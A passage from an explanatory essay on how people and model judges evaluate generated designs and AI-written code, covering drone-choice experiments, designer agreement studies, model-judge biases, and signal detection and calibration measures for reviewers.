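|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.44 | **0.47** | 0.42 |
| Hover time counts for half | **0.58** | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Payload counts for half | 0.33 | **0.60** | 0.38 |
| Price counts for half | 0.42 | 0.35 | **0.56** |

Any of the three can win. Even equal weights involve a judgement, because each score depends on the scale used. Suppose the generator adds F, which fits the hatch, hovers for 20 minutes, carries 14 kg and costs $1,200. The payload scale now runs from 6 kg to 14 kg, so B's 10 kg scores 0.5 instead of 1. With equal weights, B falls from first place to last and A wins, although neither drone has changed.

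The team would probably find it easier to compare drones directly. Drone A costs $400 more than drone E, hovers ten minutes longer and carries a kilogram less. Someone who has searched a hillside at night can say whether the extra hover time is worth the higher price and smaller payload, but might have no idea what percentage of a total score hover time should count for.

### An experiment with pictures and figures

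Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well people choose among generated drones. The 156 participants were 29 drone hobbyists and pilots at a US university and 127 students from an engineering design course. Everyone worked on three problems, choosing from 2, 8 and 16 drones taken from *AircraftVerse*. They judged each set from interactive 3D pictures, from performance figures with a chart, and from both together. The figures included hover time, lift, speed, range and cost.

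This is how often they picked the drone that the researchers had determined to be the best, with the two groups combined:

| Number of drones | Random guess | Pictures only | Figures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 97% | 65% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1% | 47% | 31% |
| 16 | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |

People who saw only pictures did much worse than someone choosing at random. The pictures drew them towards conventional designs, which are symmetrical and have all their propellers level with the body. When choosing between two drones, where a random choice would be right about half the time, 89% of participants wrongly chose the conventional one. The favorite among the eight drones was an ordinary-looking one with four propellers, which 42% chose. It was the most expensive of the eight, and just two participants picked it when shown only the numbers.

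Among all survey respondents, including four professionals from a large aerospace company, 155 picked the better of the two drones from the figures alone. Seeing pictures alongside the figures led 55 of those 155 to switch to the conventional drone.

Students and drone hobbyists did about equally well when given only numbers. When given both pictures and numbers, the students scored higher on all three problems. The largest gap was on the problem with eight drones, where students scored 34% and hobbyists 17%. With only 29 hobbyists, these differences could be due to chance, but flying drones as a hobby gave no visible advantage.

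The researchers suggest that a large number of options can overwhelm people, but the experiment can't show this because each number of drones always went with the same problem. The problem with two drones was also easier because it required no trade-off. One drone hovered twice as long as the other, lifted almost twice as much and cost less, whereas the best of the eight and the best of the 16 were both fairly expensive. Half the students saw the 16 drones before the eight, which made no significant difference to accuracy, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Compared with random guessing, people did better with 16 drones (nearly seven times as good) than with eight (nearly four times).

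### What the best drone was best at

The researchers conclude that figures alone led to the best choices. To decide which drone was best, they ranked those on the Pareto front with a formula. It compares each drone with an imaginary one that has the best value on every criterion and another that has the worst. The formula gave equal weight to four criteria: hover time, thrust, effective lift (what the drone can carry beyond its own weight) and cost. The values for all four came from a simulator or a parts list.

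The formula therefore gave some advantage to participants with the figures, because they could read off most of what it used, while those with only pictures could read off none of it. Thrust and lift also both measure how much a drone can raise, so "equal" weights gave lifting power about half of the total.

The instructions included requirements that the scoring formula did not cover. One problem required a wildfire-monitoring drone that could fly steadily in a cross-wind, and told participants to consider factors that the simulation might have missed. The requirements, such as low maintenance, varied between problems, but the formula stayed the same, so participants could lose marks for following the instructions.

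Some of the answers counted as wrong look like sensible trade-offs. The official best of the 16 drones hovered longest and lifted most, but cost $1,584. Another cost $646 and hovered for 28 seconds less. Thirty-seven participants chose it from the figures, and more hobbyists chose it than the official best.

Pictures also contain information that is missing from the numbers. In the problem with two drones, the winner's frame had 12 rods and eight connectors, while the conventional drone had six rods and no connectors. Each joint has to be inspected and can work loose. The researchers suggest that a participant who switched to the simpler frame may have been thinking of that, or may just have liked its looks. Nobody built the drones to test which choices would have worked.

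The experiment supports only the conclusion that people choose better without pictures when the numbers cover everything that matters. It is unclear whether pictures help or hurt when the numbers leave something out.

The four professionals are too few for statistics, but their choices are suggestive. From the numbers alone, all four found the official best of two drones, three found the best of eight and one found the best of 16. When pictures were added, one found the best of two, and none found the best of eight or 16. One professional recognized the official best of the eight from its numbers, but he pointed out flaws that he thought would make it impractical and chose a drone that looked more reliable.

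Shown 16 drones with pictures and figures, all four chose the same one. It had six rods and no connectors, while the official winner had 18 rods and 12 connectors and cost about twice as much. That seems a good choice, but all four answers were wrong under the formula. Their choice between the two drones is harder to defend. Three of the four took the conventional drone, and a simpler frame would have to be worth a great deal to justify hovering half as long, lifting about half as much and costing $187 more.

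### What engineers add to a simulation

A simulation covers only the loads and conditions that somebody entered. If nobody entered the weight of a technician leaning on a bracket, the software may remove the material needed to support her. Engineers who have watched people use, repair and misuse equipment can add the missing load.

In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland gives examples of what an engineer has to add for spacecraft parts, such as room for technicians' hands during assembly or a clear path for a laser beam or optical sensor. He also says the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin, which an engineer can spot by eye. The parts then go through standard stress analysis, and according to the account, his team found that the process lowers risk. McClelland is describing his own method, and the account doesn't compare it with the work of engineers who skip the visual check.

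The CubeSat designers also found that generated shapes could be hard to make and hard to measure, which a workshop must do to confirm that the finished part matches the drawing. The software revealed little about how it reached its results, which limited what the designers could do to check them. They recommend weighing the benefit of a lighter part against the time it takes to set up and complete the study.

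Much of this knowledge can go into the brief once somebody has thought of it. For example, an engineer can specify room for a hand as a region that must stay empty, and the software will keep it empty in every design. Engineering standards set such requirements for whole industries. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes a system that designed the foundation for a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine, checking every proposal against physics calculations and codified safety limits. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design approval in principle. This is good evidence that software can apply written rules without an engineer choosing at each step. But approval in principle is an early stage, and it doesn't show how the foundation would hold up after years at sea.

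### When an unusual design looks wrong

McClelland told Digital Engineering 24/7 that people can tell right answers from wrong ones by how they look, because they know the shapes of trees, animals and bones. This is plausible for a bracket, which has to carry weight without snapping, as a branch does, but less plausible for a machine that resembles nothing in nature.

The physicist Rana Adhikari, who works on the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, led a team that used AI to design new detectors from lenses, mirrors and lasers. He told Quanta Magazine that the first designs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything" and looked like a mess. An expert who trusted that reaction would have thrown them all away. Adhikari's team instead worked out how to clean up the designs until physicists could interpret the ideas in them.

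One way to tell whether an engineer is rejecting a design out of knowledge or habit is to ask her what she expects to go wrong. Her answer needs to be more specific than "That drone looks odd," which the team can't test. If she predicts that the drone's uneven propellers will make it drift in a cross-wind, the team can simulate a cross-wind or fly a prototype. If the drone drifts, cross-wind stability becomes a constraint on the next set of designs; otherwise, the drone stays on the list. Testing takes time, so it makes sense mainly when the design she wants to reject is much better on paper than the one she prefers.

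Experience helps only if the engineer uses it. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) tested a tool that recommends where to place the next gear in a gear train.

A participant who knew little about gears said he would trust the AI and take its top pick. An experienced gear designer did much the same. When the tool rated every placement as equally likely, he became frustrated and indecisive instead of using his own intuition.

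## Judging looks, usability and fit to the brief

A designer who thinks a poster looks shoddy can't test that judgment the way an engineer can fly a drone to see whether it drifts in a cross-wind. Even if the poster draws a crowd, people may have come for the free coffee it advertised. Designers do have methods for judging such work, but how much they agree depends heavily on the question they are answering.

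### Four ways to judge a design

Suppose the tennis club wants a poster for its open day. The brief asks for a welcoming poster for parents of young children, with a date and web address that people can read from across the street. In a critique, a designer compares the poster with the brief line by line. "The date is pale yellow on white, so nobody across the street will read it" is a useful comment because the club can check it by printing the poster and looking at it from that distance. "It isn't welcoming" depends much more on who is looking, but a good critic will point to a cause, such as a photograph of an empty court.

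In a usability inspection, a specialist carries out typical tasks on an interface and checks it against general principles, such as always showing people what the system is doing. If a member presses "Book" and nothing changes for four seconds, she may press it again, so the inspector records the problem and rates its severity. Inspections are cheap because no members take part, but two inspectors often report different problems. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect, and the usual remedy is to use several inspectors.

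A third method is to collect independent expert ratings. The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the best-known version, the consensual assessment technique, in the early 1980s to measure creativity. People who know the field rate the pieces independently, in random order, comparing them with one another rather than with an ideal. They get no definition of creativity and no training in how to apply one. The researcher then checks whether the ratings agree, and uses their average as the measure of creativity only if they do.

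In a blind pairwise choice, the judge picks between two designs for the same brief without knowing who or what made them. *FigmaEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on interface design, also hides the automated scores and randomizes which design appears on the left. Its reviewers consider whether each design meets all the requirements, how it organizes information, how it looks and how usable it is. Hiding other people's opinions also matters, because they can sway the judge. *UI-Bench* (2025), another test of design tools, cites a finding that one early up-vote can raise an online post's final score by about 25%.

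### Turning choices into scores

Researchers usually summarize pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each design a strength. If design A has strength a and design B has strength b, then

P(A preferred to B) = a/(a + b)

If the club's poster A has strength 3 and poster B has strength 1, a designer prefers A with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. In practice, a computer finds the strengths that best fit the choices designers have already made, often counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same probability, and a high strength doesn't show that a design is good.

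The formula can also be used to predict how often designers will disagree. Two designers who choose independently between these posters will both pick A 56% of the time and both pick B 6% of the time, so they will agree on about 62% of such pairs, even though A is a clear favorite.

### How far designers agree

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), the largest of the recent studies, had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed even less about how much better the winner was. One designer called a screen "much better" in 0.2% of pairs and another in 94%, which is a good reason to ask only which design is better.

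Designers agreed most about forms, at 72%, and least about login, camera, media player and terms pages, at 54–57%. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more when a screen has a structured layout and one clear main action. That can't be the whole explanation, since most login pages have both.

Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on the 106 most contested pairs. They often noticed the same features but valued them differently. Some wanted a short list of options, while others wanted everything in view. A dark color scheme looked expensive to some and hard to read to others. GPT-5 sorted the explanations into these themes, which are therefore partly one model's interpretation.

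*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studied posters, logos, social media posts and similar work from four image generators. Two panels of five professional designers compared the images in pairs on nine criteria, with 80 briefs for each. The panels split 3–2 on 47% of the pairs and were unanimous on 17%. Five people flipping coins would split 3–2 on 62.5% and be unanimous on 6%, so the designers shared some taste, but not much. These splits imply that two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs. Agreement was highest, at about 61%, on whether the requested text appeared correctly, and lowest, at about 55%, on color harmony.

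The designers disagreed even about fit to the brief when the question was loose. They also flagged images containing things the brief hadn't asked for. One designer found a major fault of this kind in 3% of images, and another found one in 26%.

In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), designers tried out pairs of working websites and chose the more usable one. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), experts judged a system's suggestions for improving usability. In *TO-Agents* (2026), people rated how well computer-generated shapes matched a stated preference. The table uses the same agreement scale as the ratings of code summaries, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The studies calculated agreement with different formulas, so small differences between rows mean little.

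| What people judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between model judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile app screens | 0.25 | about 0.15 (GPT-5) |
| Posters, logos and similar work | about 0.15 | 0 to 0.09 (nine models) |
| Websites in use | 0.31 | |
| Usability suggestions | 0.72 | 0.48 (GPT-5.4), 0.59 (GPT-5.5) |
| Generated shapes, first set | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

The website designers compared two sites that the same model had built from the same prompt, so the sites were often alike and some disagreement was likely. Disagreement is also likely in many real choices, because a generator's options tend to resemble one another.

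The app-screen and graphic-design studies asked only designers, so they can't show whether users or complete novices would have the same preferences. A club that wants to know whether parents like its poster still needs to ask parents.

### Model judges of design

GPT-5 picked the same app screen as a given designer 57.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than another designer would have. The nine judges that Zhu and colleagues tested did worse, matching the panel's majority on 50–54% of pairs. Six of them were language models that can read images. Order can affect their choices, as it can when models judge code. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models chose the same side again, and therefore the other image, in 44% to 87% of pairs. All six were open models, and some were small, so stronger models may do better.

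The paper compares these results with a human figure of 74.1%, the rate at which designers agreed with the majority of their own panel. This puts the models at an unfair disadvantage, because each designer's own vote counts toward that majority. Five people flipping coins would score 69% by this measure. The panel's results imply that a designer would match the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting an even split as half a match. A small model that the researchers trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, so it may already predict the panel's choices about as well as another designer would.

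Many researchers use model judges to rank systems, which is easier than judging single designs. *PixelBench* (2026) has GPT-6 Astra score pixel art one picture at a time, checks the scores against human rankings, and uses 100 pictures to assess each system. Random errors in the scores partly cancel out over 100 pictures, but not when a club uses a model to choose one poster. In the second set of shapes in *TO-Agents*, the model judge agreed with individual people no better than chance, but its average scores still followed theirs.

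Systematic errors don't cancel out. The judge of usability suggestions was too generous at first, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that asked it to be conservative raised its agreement with the experts from 0.40 to 0.48. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models whether a photographer would find a model's critique or a person's more useful. Cutting the model's critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 made every judge favor them less often, by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude Opus 5. The shorter critiques may have been less useful, but a judge that favors longer text would produce the same result.

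### When one choice is right

One design can be better than another even when judges often disagree. If 75% of designers prefer poster A, a panel of five will choose it about 90% of the time, and the club can reasonably call it the better poster. If only 60% prefer it, a panel of five will choose it 68% of the time, so another panel might well choose the other poster. A 3–2 split is weak evidence of which design is better, and someone who voted with the minority has not made a mistake.

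Some of the disagreement comes from lasting personal taste. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model on each designer's choices, and these models correctly predicted the same designer's other choices 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on everyone's choices. Inconsistency may explain some of the rest, because designers sometimes changed their minds while deciding, but the researchers didn't measure how often designers would repeat their own choices.

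Specific questions have right answers much more often. Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, asked two professional designers whether pairs of images showed the same object, character, logo or space, and the designers agreed on 96% of the pairs. A poster with the wrong date is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of its colors. Such requirements are hard constraints, like the width of the rescue team's drone, and only the choice among designs that meet them is a matter of preference.

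### Do people drift towards the middle option?

Image generators often show their results in a grid. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) tested whether this draws people to the design in the middle of the range. The posters covered eight themes and ranged from sparse (−3) to busy (+3), with two similar posters, 0 and 0′, at the midpoint. Fifty people, 60% of whom had some design training, saw eight posters at a time in random positions and picked the one they liked most.

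| Set | Posters shown | Chose one of the two counted central posters |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0′, +1, +2, +3 | 56% |
| Similar | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0′, 0, +1, +1 | 34% |

Random choice would give 25% in both rows. Chen and Jiao conclude that people favor middle options more strongly when the options are more varied, so a generator that offers more diverse designs may not lead people to choose more diverse ones.

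Comparing the two rows doesn't support that conclusion. The similar sets had four posters at the center, but only two were counted. If the other two were equally popular, the four together received about 68% of the choices in the similar sets, more than central posters received in the varied sets. But half of all random choices would have landed on one of those four, so the two kinds of set can't be compared fairly on this measure.

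The 56% in the varied sets is more interesting, since two of the eight posters took over half of the choices. But it doesn't prove a bias, because the central posters were moderately busy, and people may like moderately busy posters or find the extremes badly designed. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. Chen and Jiao also mention that people often avoid extremes and favor compromises, which could explain the result without any special effect of seeing designs in a grid.

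They also made the posters by hand to control the variety, and gave people no brief. A real set of generated posters might include one with misspelled text and another with a strange hand. Those flaws would probably matter more than where a poster falls on a scale from sparse to busy.

### Twelve designers and 1,019 choices

Ren and colleagues tested whole projects rather than single images. A brief might ask for 6, 14 or 24 items, such as concept images, a slide deck and a video, all for the same product. Twelve professional designers made 1,019 blind choices across 185 such tasks, each time picking which of two sets they would hand to the client.

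The researchers were testing their own system, Design Anything, which keeps a record of the brief and of earlier decisions while an AI model works. Designers chose its sets in 82% of comparisons with OpenDesign and 70% of comparisons with OpenAI's Codex. In comparisons with JarvisHub, they chose Design Anything's sets 51% of the time and JarvisHub's 37% of the time, and called the rest ties. Both systems in each comparison used the same language model.

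The designers didn't know which system had made which set, and the sides were random, so favoritism is unlikely. But the builders could have influenced the result earlier, since they wrote the tasks with a model's help and chose the competitors. They also ran their system on small subsets of the final tasks during development, though they say this was only to fix infrastructure failures. An outside group with its own briefs might find a smaller lead.

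OpenDesign and JarvisHub satisfied nearly the same share of the briefs' factual requirements, 70% and 68%. Yet under the fitted Bradley–Terry model, JarvisHub has an average 49% chance of beating another system in the study, while OpenDesign has only 22%. The designers must have cared about much besides those facts, so a count of satisfied requirements is a poor substitute for their overall judgement.

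### Designers who work to a model's score

Online advertisements are unusual because their success can be measured in clicks and purchases. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers at a Japanese company that has used predicted scores for advertisements since 2020. The scores come from a model trained on about 100,000 past advertisements. Designers compare the scores of several candidates and must keep revising until one scores higher than the campaign's current best advertisement. They submit around nine designs a day.

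Many of the designers liked having help with decisions. One said the score ended the "endless design time", and others found it reassuring or used it to justify a bold idea to the sales team. Another said that a woman in her twenties making advertisements for men in their sixties shouldn't trust her own taste, and that the model could stand in for a man she had no way to ask.

Ten of the 12 complained about spending time on small adjustments only to get a winning score. The scores came without reasons, so they had to guess what to change. One experienced designer said that a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a campaign aimed at women, and that text that was hard to read also got higher scores. Several said the tool had reversed how they think. They used to picture the finished design and work towards it, but now they start without a goal and keep whichever candidate scores best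 at each step. Two worried about losing the ability to explain their choices, or about doing less of the thinking.

These are opinions, and the interviews don't show whether the advertisements became better or worse. Most of the researchers work for the parent company, which built the tool, and the designers took part during working hours, but the designers still criticized the tool quite freely. We also can't tell whether the designer or the score was right when they disagreed. The score predicts how customers will behave and doesn't measure whether the design looks good, and one designer noted that advertisements with winning scores didn't always perform better than the old one in actual use.

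### Choosing compared with designing

An expert designer does more than choose from a generated set. She may decide that the club needs a sign-up page more than a poster, reject all eight posters because they are aimed at serious players, or redraw half of the best one. No experiment described here compares the results of that work with those of choosing alone, so there is no good evidence that choosing alone works as well.

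The nearest study is *How Generative AI Supports Human in Conceptual Design* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), a small experiment with novices. In mid-2023, 20 people with less than four years of design training had 20 minutes to design a baby chair and another 20 to design a set of musical bricks. Five worked without AI, five with GPT-3.5, five with the image generator Midjourney and five with both. Five professional designers then rated the 40 designs independently, in random order. This resembles Amabile's technique, except that the raters received definitions of the criteria. Their agreement was 0.66, much higher than in the pairwise studies, perhaps because novices' designs differ more in quality than the outputs of good generators.

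The groups with AI averaged between 4.10 and 4.34 out of 7, and the group without it averaged 3.59. But these overall scores are unweighted averages of five criteria, including cost, and a higher cost score meant a more expensive design, so expensive designs gained points. Reversing the cost scale puts all three AI groups at about 4.0 and the group without AI at 3.8. Most of the remaining difference comes from novelty, where the group with both tools scored 4.9 and the group without AI scored 3.2.

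Besides choosing among ideas, the people with AI wrote prompts and combined and revised ideas, and 13 of the 15 said that people had led the selection and evaluation. Two of those working without AI said they had gone straight to one design without comparing alternatives. Having options to look through may therefore prompt novices to do some judging that they would otherwise skip. In the experiment, AI helped novices produce more novel concepts, but there were no expert designers to compare them with.

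The pairwise studies can't answer the question because designers had no way to say that neither design was good enough. In two of the studies they had to prefer one design, and in the 1,019 comparisons they could also call a tie. The data therefore don't show when designers would have rejected the whole set, which is one of the expert moves in question.

Choosing among options can never give a result better than the best one. Ren and colleagues show five sets of pictures made for a story in which two otters on a railway journey swap matching cases. In one set, the otters turn into humans in some of the pictures. Another uses the same image for two stages of the action, in a third the cases are never returned, and a fourth lacks three of the 14 items. A client who picked any of these four would get a flawed story, while a designer could take the third and redraw its last frame. In *Improving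 User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), designers ranked generated screens and also commented on them, marked them up, or downloaded an editable file and improved it. Only the edited files show what the designers would have made instead.

Many professionals believe that their contribution is taste. One of the advertising designers said that AI can guarantee a certain level but "the visual quality depends on the designer's skills", though a colleague said she didn't trust her own sensitivity. The measurements give limited support to the idea that experts share the same taste. When choosing the better of two designs, they agree more often than chance would predict, but on graphic design they split 3–2 nearly half the time. If expert designers do get much better results than people who only choose between designs, it is probably more because they know what to ask for,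 what to reject and what to change than because they are better at choosing.

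## Measuring the skill

A test of evaluation skill needs items with known answers. In design, these are mostly items about hard constraints, such as a poster's date or a drone's width. Code offers many more, because a single failing example can prove a program is faulty.

### Building a test

Suppose the firm that maintains the tennis club's website wants to know how well its programmers review AI-written changes. It collects 40 small pull requests, each with the request that led to it, and asks every programmer to accept or reject each one.

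About half of the 40 test items should be sound. If all were faulty, a programmer who rejected everything unread would get full marks, and the others would soon learn that suspicion raises their scores. With a more realistic 10% faulty, the test would contain only four faulty items, too few to tell a good reviewer from a lucky one. The firm should expect people to do somewhat worse at work than on the test, because faults are rarer there and attention drifts.

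People may find seeded faults easier to spot than natural ones, as GPT-4-turbo did, so the test should also include faults that agents made on their own. Some items should be missing necessary code, like the cancellation function that never checks who owns the booking, to test whether people notice omissions as well as incorrect lines.

For every faulty item, the firm needs an input that makes the program fail. Soundness is harder to establish, since nobody can try every input. If a programmer finds a real fault in an item marked sound, the firm should correct its answer key. It should also ask programmers to name the problem when they reject an item, because someone who rejects the cancellation function over the wording of its error messages hasn't found the fault.

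A test with no time limit partly measures patience, and one with a very short limit measures reading speed. A trial run helps to set the limit. In the trial for *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), ten students took a reasoning test with a 16-minute limit. Eight reached the last question, just meeting the usual standard that 80% of test-takers should get that far.

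Finally, after each verdict the programmer states how likely she is to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

### Separating ability from leaning

One programmer may catch more faults than another because she understands the code better, or only because she rejects more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that faulty items look worse to the judge on average than sound ones, with some overlap, and that she rejects whatever looks worse than some threshold. Her ability is the distance between the two averages, and her leaning toward accepting or rejecting is where she sets the threshold.

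The hit rate is the share of faulty items she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones. The function z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Ability, written d′ ("d-prime"), and leaning, written c (the "criterion"), are then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

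In the experiment on assertions, programmers caught 49% of the faulty assertions and rejected 26% of the sound ones. Since z(0.49) is −0.025 and z(0.26) is −0.643, d′ is about 0.62 and c is about 0.33. A d′ of 0 would mean guessing. With a d′ of 0.62, someone who saw one faulty and one sound assertion side by side should pick out the faulty one about 67% of the time. The positive c means that the programmers leaned toward accepting assertions.

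The same formulas fit judges from earlier sections:

| Judge | Faulty items caught | Sound items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Imaginary reviewer of 100 pull requests | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Java functions | 50% | 28% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python functions | 65% | 54% | 0.28 | −0.24 |

GPT-4-turbo caught more faults in Python than in Java because it leaned toward rejecting code, even though its ability was only about half as high in Python.

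Leaning explains very little of the programmers' poor result. With the same d′ and no leaning, they would have caught 62% of the faulty assertions and rejected 38% of the sound ones, and their overall accuracy would have risen only from about 61% to 62%. Telling them to be more suspicious would mostly have replaced misses with false alarms.

Their low ability also limits what their reviews could achieve. If 10 of every 100 assertions were faulty, they would accept about 5 of those and 67 of the 90 sound ones. The faulty share would fall from 10% of all assertions to about 7% of those accepted.

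A leaning toward acceptance can be sensible. When 10% of items are faulty and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone with a d′ of 0.62 makes the fewest errors by accepting practically everything, because her suspicions are so often wrong. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should have no leaning (c = 0). A firm therefore can't say which c is best until it has decided how bad each kind of error is.

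### From a group's score to one person's

The figure of 0.62 is approximate because it combines the answers of 86 people. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of faulty items and rejects 50% of sound ones, while another catches 50% and rejects 10%. Each has a d′ of 1.28, but their combined rates of 70% and 30% give only 1.05. Combining answers can also hide a few good judges among many who guess. For that reason, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, also calculated d′ for each participant.

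Individual scores are much less certain. Someone who catches every fault has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. In such cases the paper uses (hits + 0.5)/(items + 1) instead, where "items" counts only those the judge should catch. If a tester corrects everyone's rates this way on a test with five faulty and five sound items, catching all five faults instead of four raises d′ by 0.71, more than the programmers' entire score.

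A 100-item test would take three hours at the pace of the assertion experiment, and the margin of error around a d′ of 0.62 would still be about ±0.5. A firm can compare two large groups of programmers with a fairly short test, but it would need a very long one to rank two similar applicants.

Signal detection can also show whether a course improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones during training, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Some took test A before the training and test B afterwards, and others took them in the opposite order, so that any difference in difficulty between the tests would cancel out. Their d′ rose by 0.36, too much to attribute to chance. Their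 c moved by 0.12 toward answering "AI", which could be chance or a small increase in suspicion. The same design would work for courses on judging code.

### Scoring confidence

The firm can check its programmers' calibration by comparing their stated probabilities with their results. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A verdict given at 95% scores 0.0025 if right and 0.9025 if wrong, while one given at 50% scores 0.25 either way. A programmer who believes she has a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

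The imaginary reviewer felt 95% sure of each of 60 decisions and got 51 of them right, which gives a Brier score of 0.1375. If she had said 85%, her actual accuracy, she would have scored 0.1275. Her overconfidence made her score worse by 0.01, the square of the gap between 95% and 85%.

A reviewer who is right 86% of the time and says "86%" after every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence ratings don't help anyone decide which verdicts to recheck. The tester should also compare each right verdict with each wrong one and count how often the reviewer was more confident in the right one. If that happens only half the time, the ratings are useless for choosing what to recheck.

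The 0-to-5 scale in the assertion experiment can't measure calibration exactly, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### Perceived and actual performance with AI

Asking people how well they did on a whole task is easier than collecting a probability for every verdict. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 computing students in Bari and Copenhagen did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT (4o-mini) and one without. The students rated their own performance after each task. The researchers scored the programs with a rubric, then split both the ratings and the scores into high and low halves.

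In the tasks without AI, students who had rated themselves highly had about three times the odds of a high score. The relationship was not significantly different in the tasks with AI (p = 0.079), and Burelli and colleagues conclude that developers can still assess their own performance accurately when they use AI.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The coefficients in their statistical model imply that the odds were only about 1.4 times as great with AI, and a study of 60 people could easily miss a real difference of this size. Dividing people into halves also discards the size of their errors. If every student had overrated her program by the same amount, the same students would still have been in the upper half, and the overrating would not have shown up in the results.

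Burelli and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Becker and colleagues (2025) did find an error of this kind. Experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. In fact they had taken 19% longer. The experiment used the tools of early 2025, and it shows how well the developers judged their speed, not how well they judged the quality of the code.

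The students also wore sensors. Those using AI scored lower on a brain-activity measure of mental effort during the first task and blinked more during the second, which also suggests less effort. But AI use and task order together explained only about 2% of the variation in the brain measure. Neither measure can show whether a student noticed a fault, so sensors can't replace a test with known answers.

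### Vibe-coding tasks and computing tests

Some researchers ask people to build a whole application instead of asking them for verdicts. Thorgeirsson and colleagues got most of their vibe-coding tasks from a panel of eight experts: three professors, a schoolteacher, a postdoctoral researcher, two graduate students and a front-end developer. Each expert proposed a task with a plausible everyday use that a student could finish in 10–15 minutes by prompting alone. The program had to have a graphical interface and work without server-side code.

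The panelists then anonymously rated one another's proposals on five criteria, such as realism, difficulty and clarity of purpose. Three proposals had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, with little disagreement: an exam scheduler, a course-registration platform and a meal planner. The researchers merged the first two, which were similar, and added a toy application whose labels gave no clue to its purpose, so that participants couldn't rely on the model to fill in the usual features of, say, a meal planner.

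Participants explored a finished sample application and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce or extend it, without seeing the code. One of the researchers, who didn't know whose work it was, graded each feature on a four-point scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". With only one grader, we can't tell whether someone else would have given the same marks.

The final score mixes evaluation with other skills. A participant who writes an excellent first prompt may have few faults to find, and ratings of prompt quality correlated with the scores at 0.48. In the trial run, some students overlooked features of the sample application, so the researchers added a notice telling participants which features they hadn't yet tried. The notice makes sense for a test of building software by prompt, but it removes much of the work of deciding what to check.

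The rule against server-side code also excludes the double booking and the missing ownership check, since both faults are in code that runs on the server. Someone could do very well on these tasks and still approve a website that shows Anna's phone number to Ben.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues also used a computing achievement test called the SCS1. It uses pseudocode, an informal notation that doesn't favor people who know a particular programming language. Their short version had a 25-minute limit and 12 questions, with four on definitions, four on working out what a piece of code does, and four on completing code. Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a test's questions rank people, was 0.73. That is acceptable for research but rather low for a decision about one person's job.

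Reviewers have to work out what code does, as people taking the SCS1 do, but they must also choose which code to trace, which the SCS1 doesn't require. SCS1 scores correlated at 0.39 with scores on the vibe-coding tasks, accounting for about 15% of the variation in them. The 100 students took both tests in a laboratory session of under two hours. Nobody followed them into jobs, so neither test has been shown to predict performance at work.

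### Asking people to explain code

Teachers can also ask students to explain code that an AI system wrote for them. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes a measure called the explainability gap. The paper describes it both as the difference between how complex the code is and how well the student understands it, and as the difference between the student's rating of her own understanding and what she can demonstrate. These could easily disagree, since a student who knows that she doesn't understand a difficult program has a large gap by the first description and none by the second.

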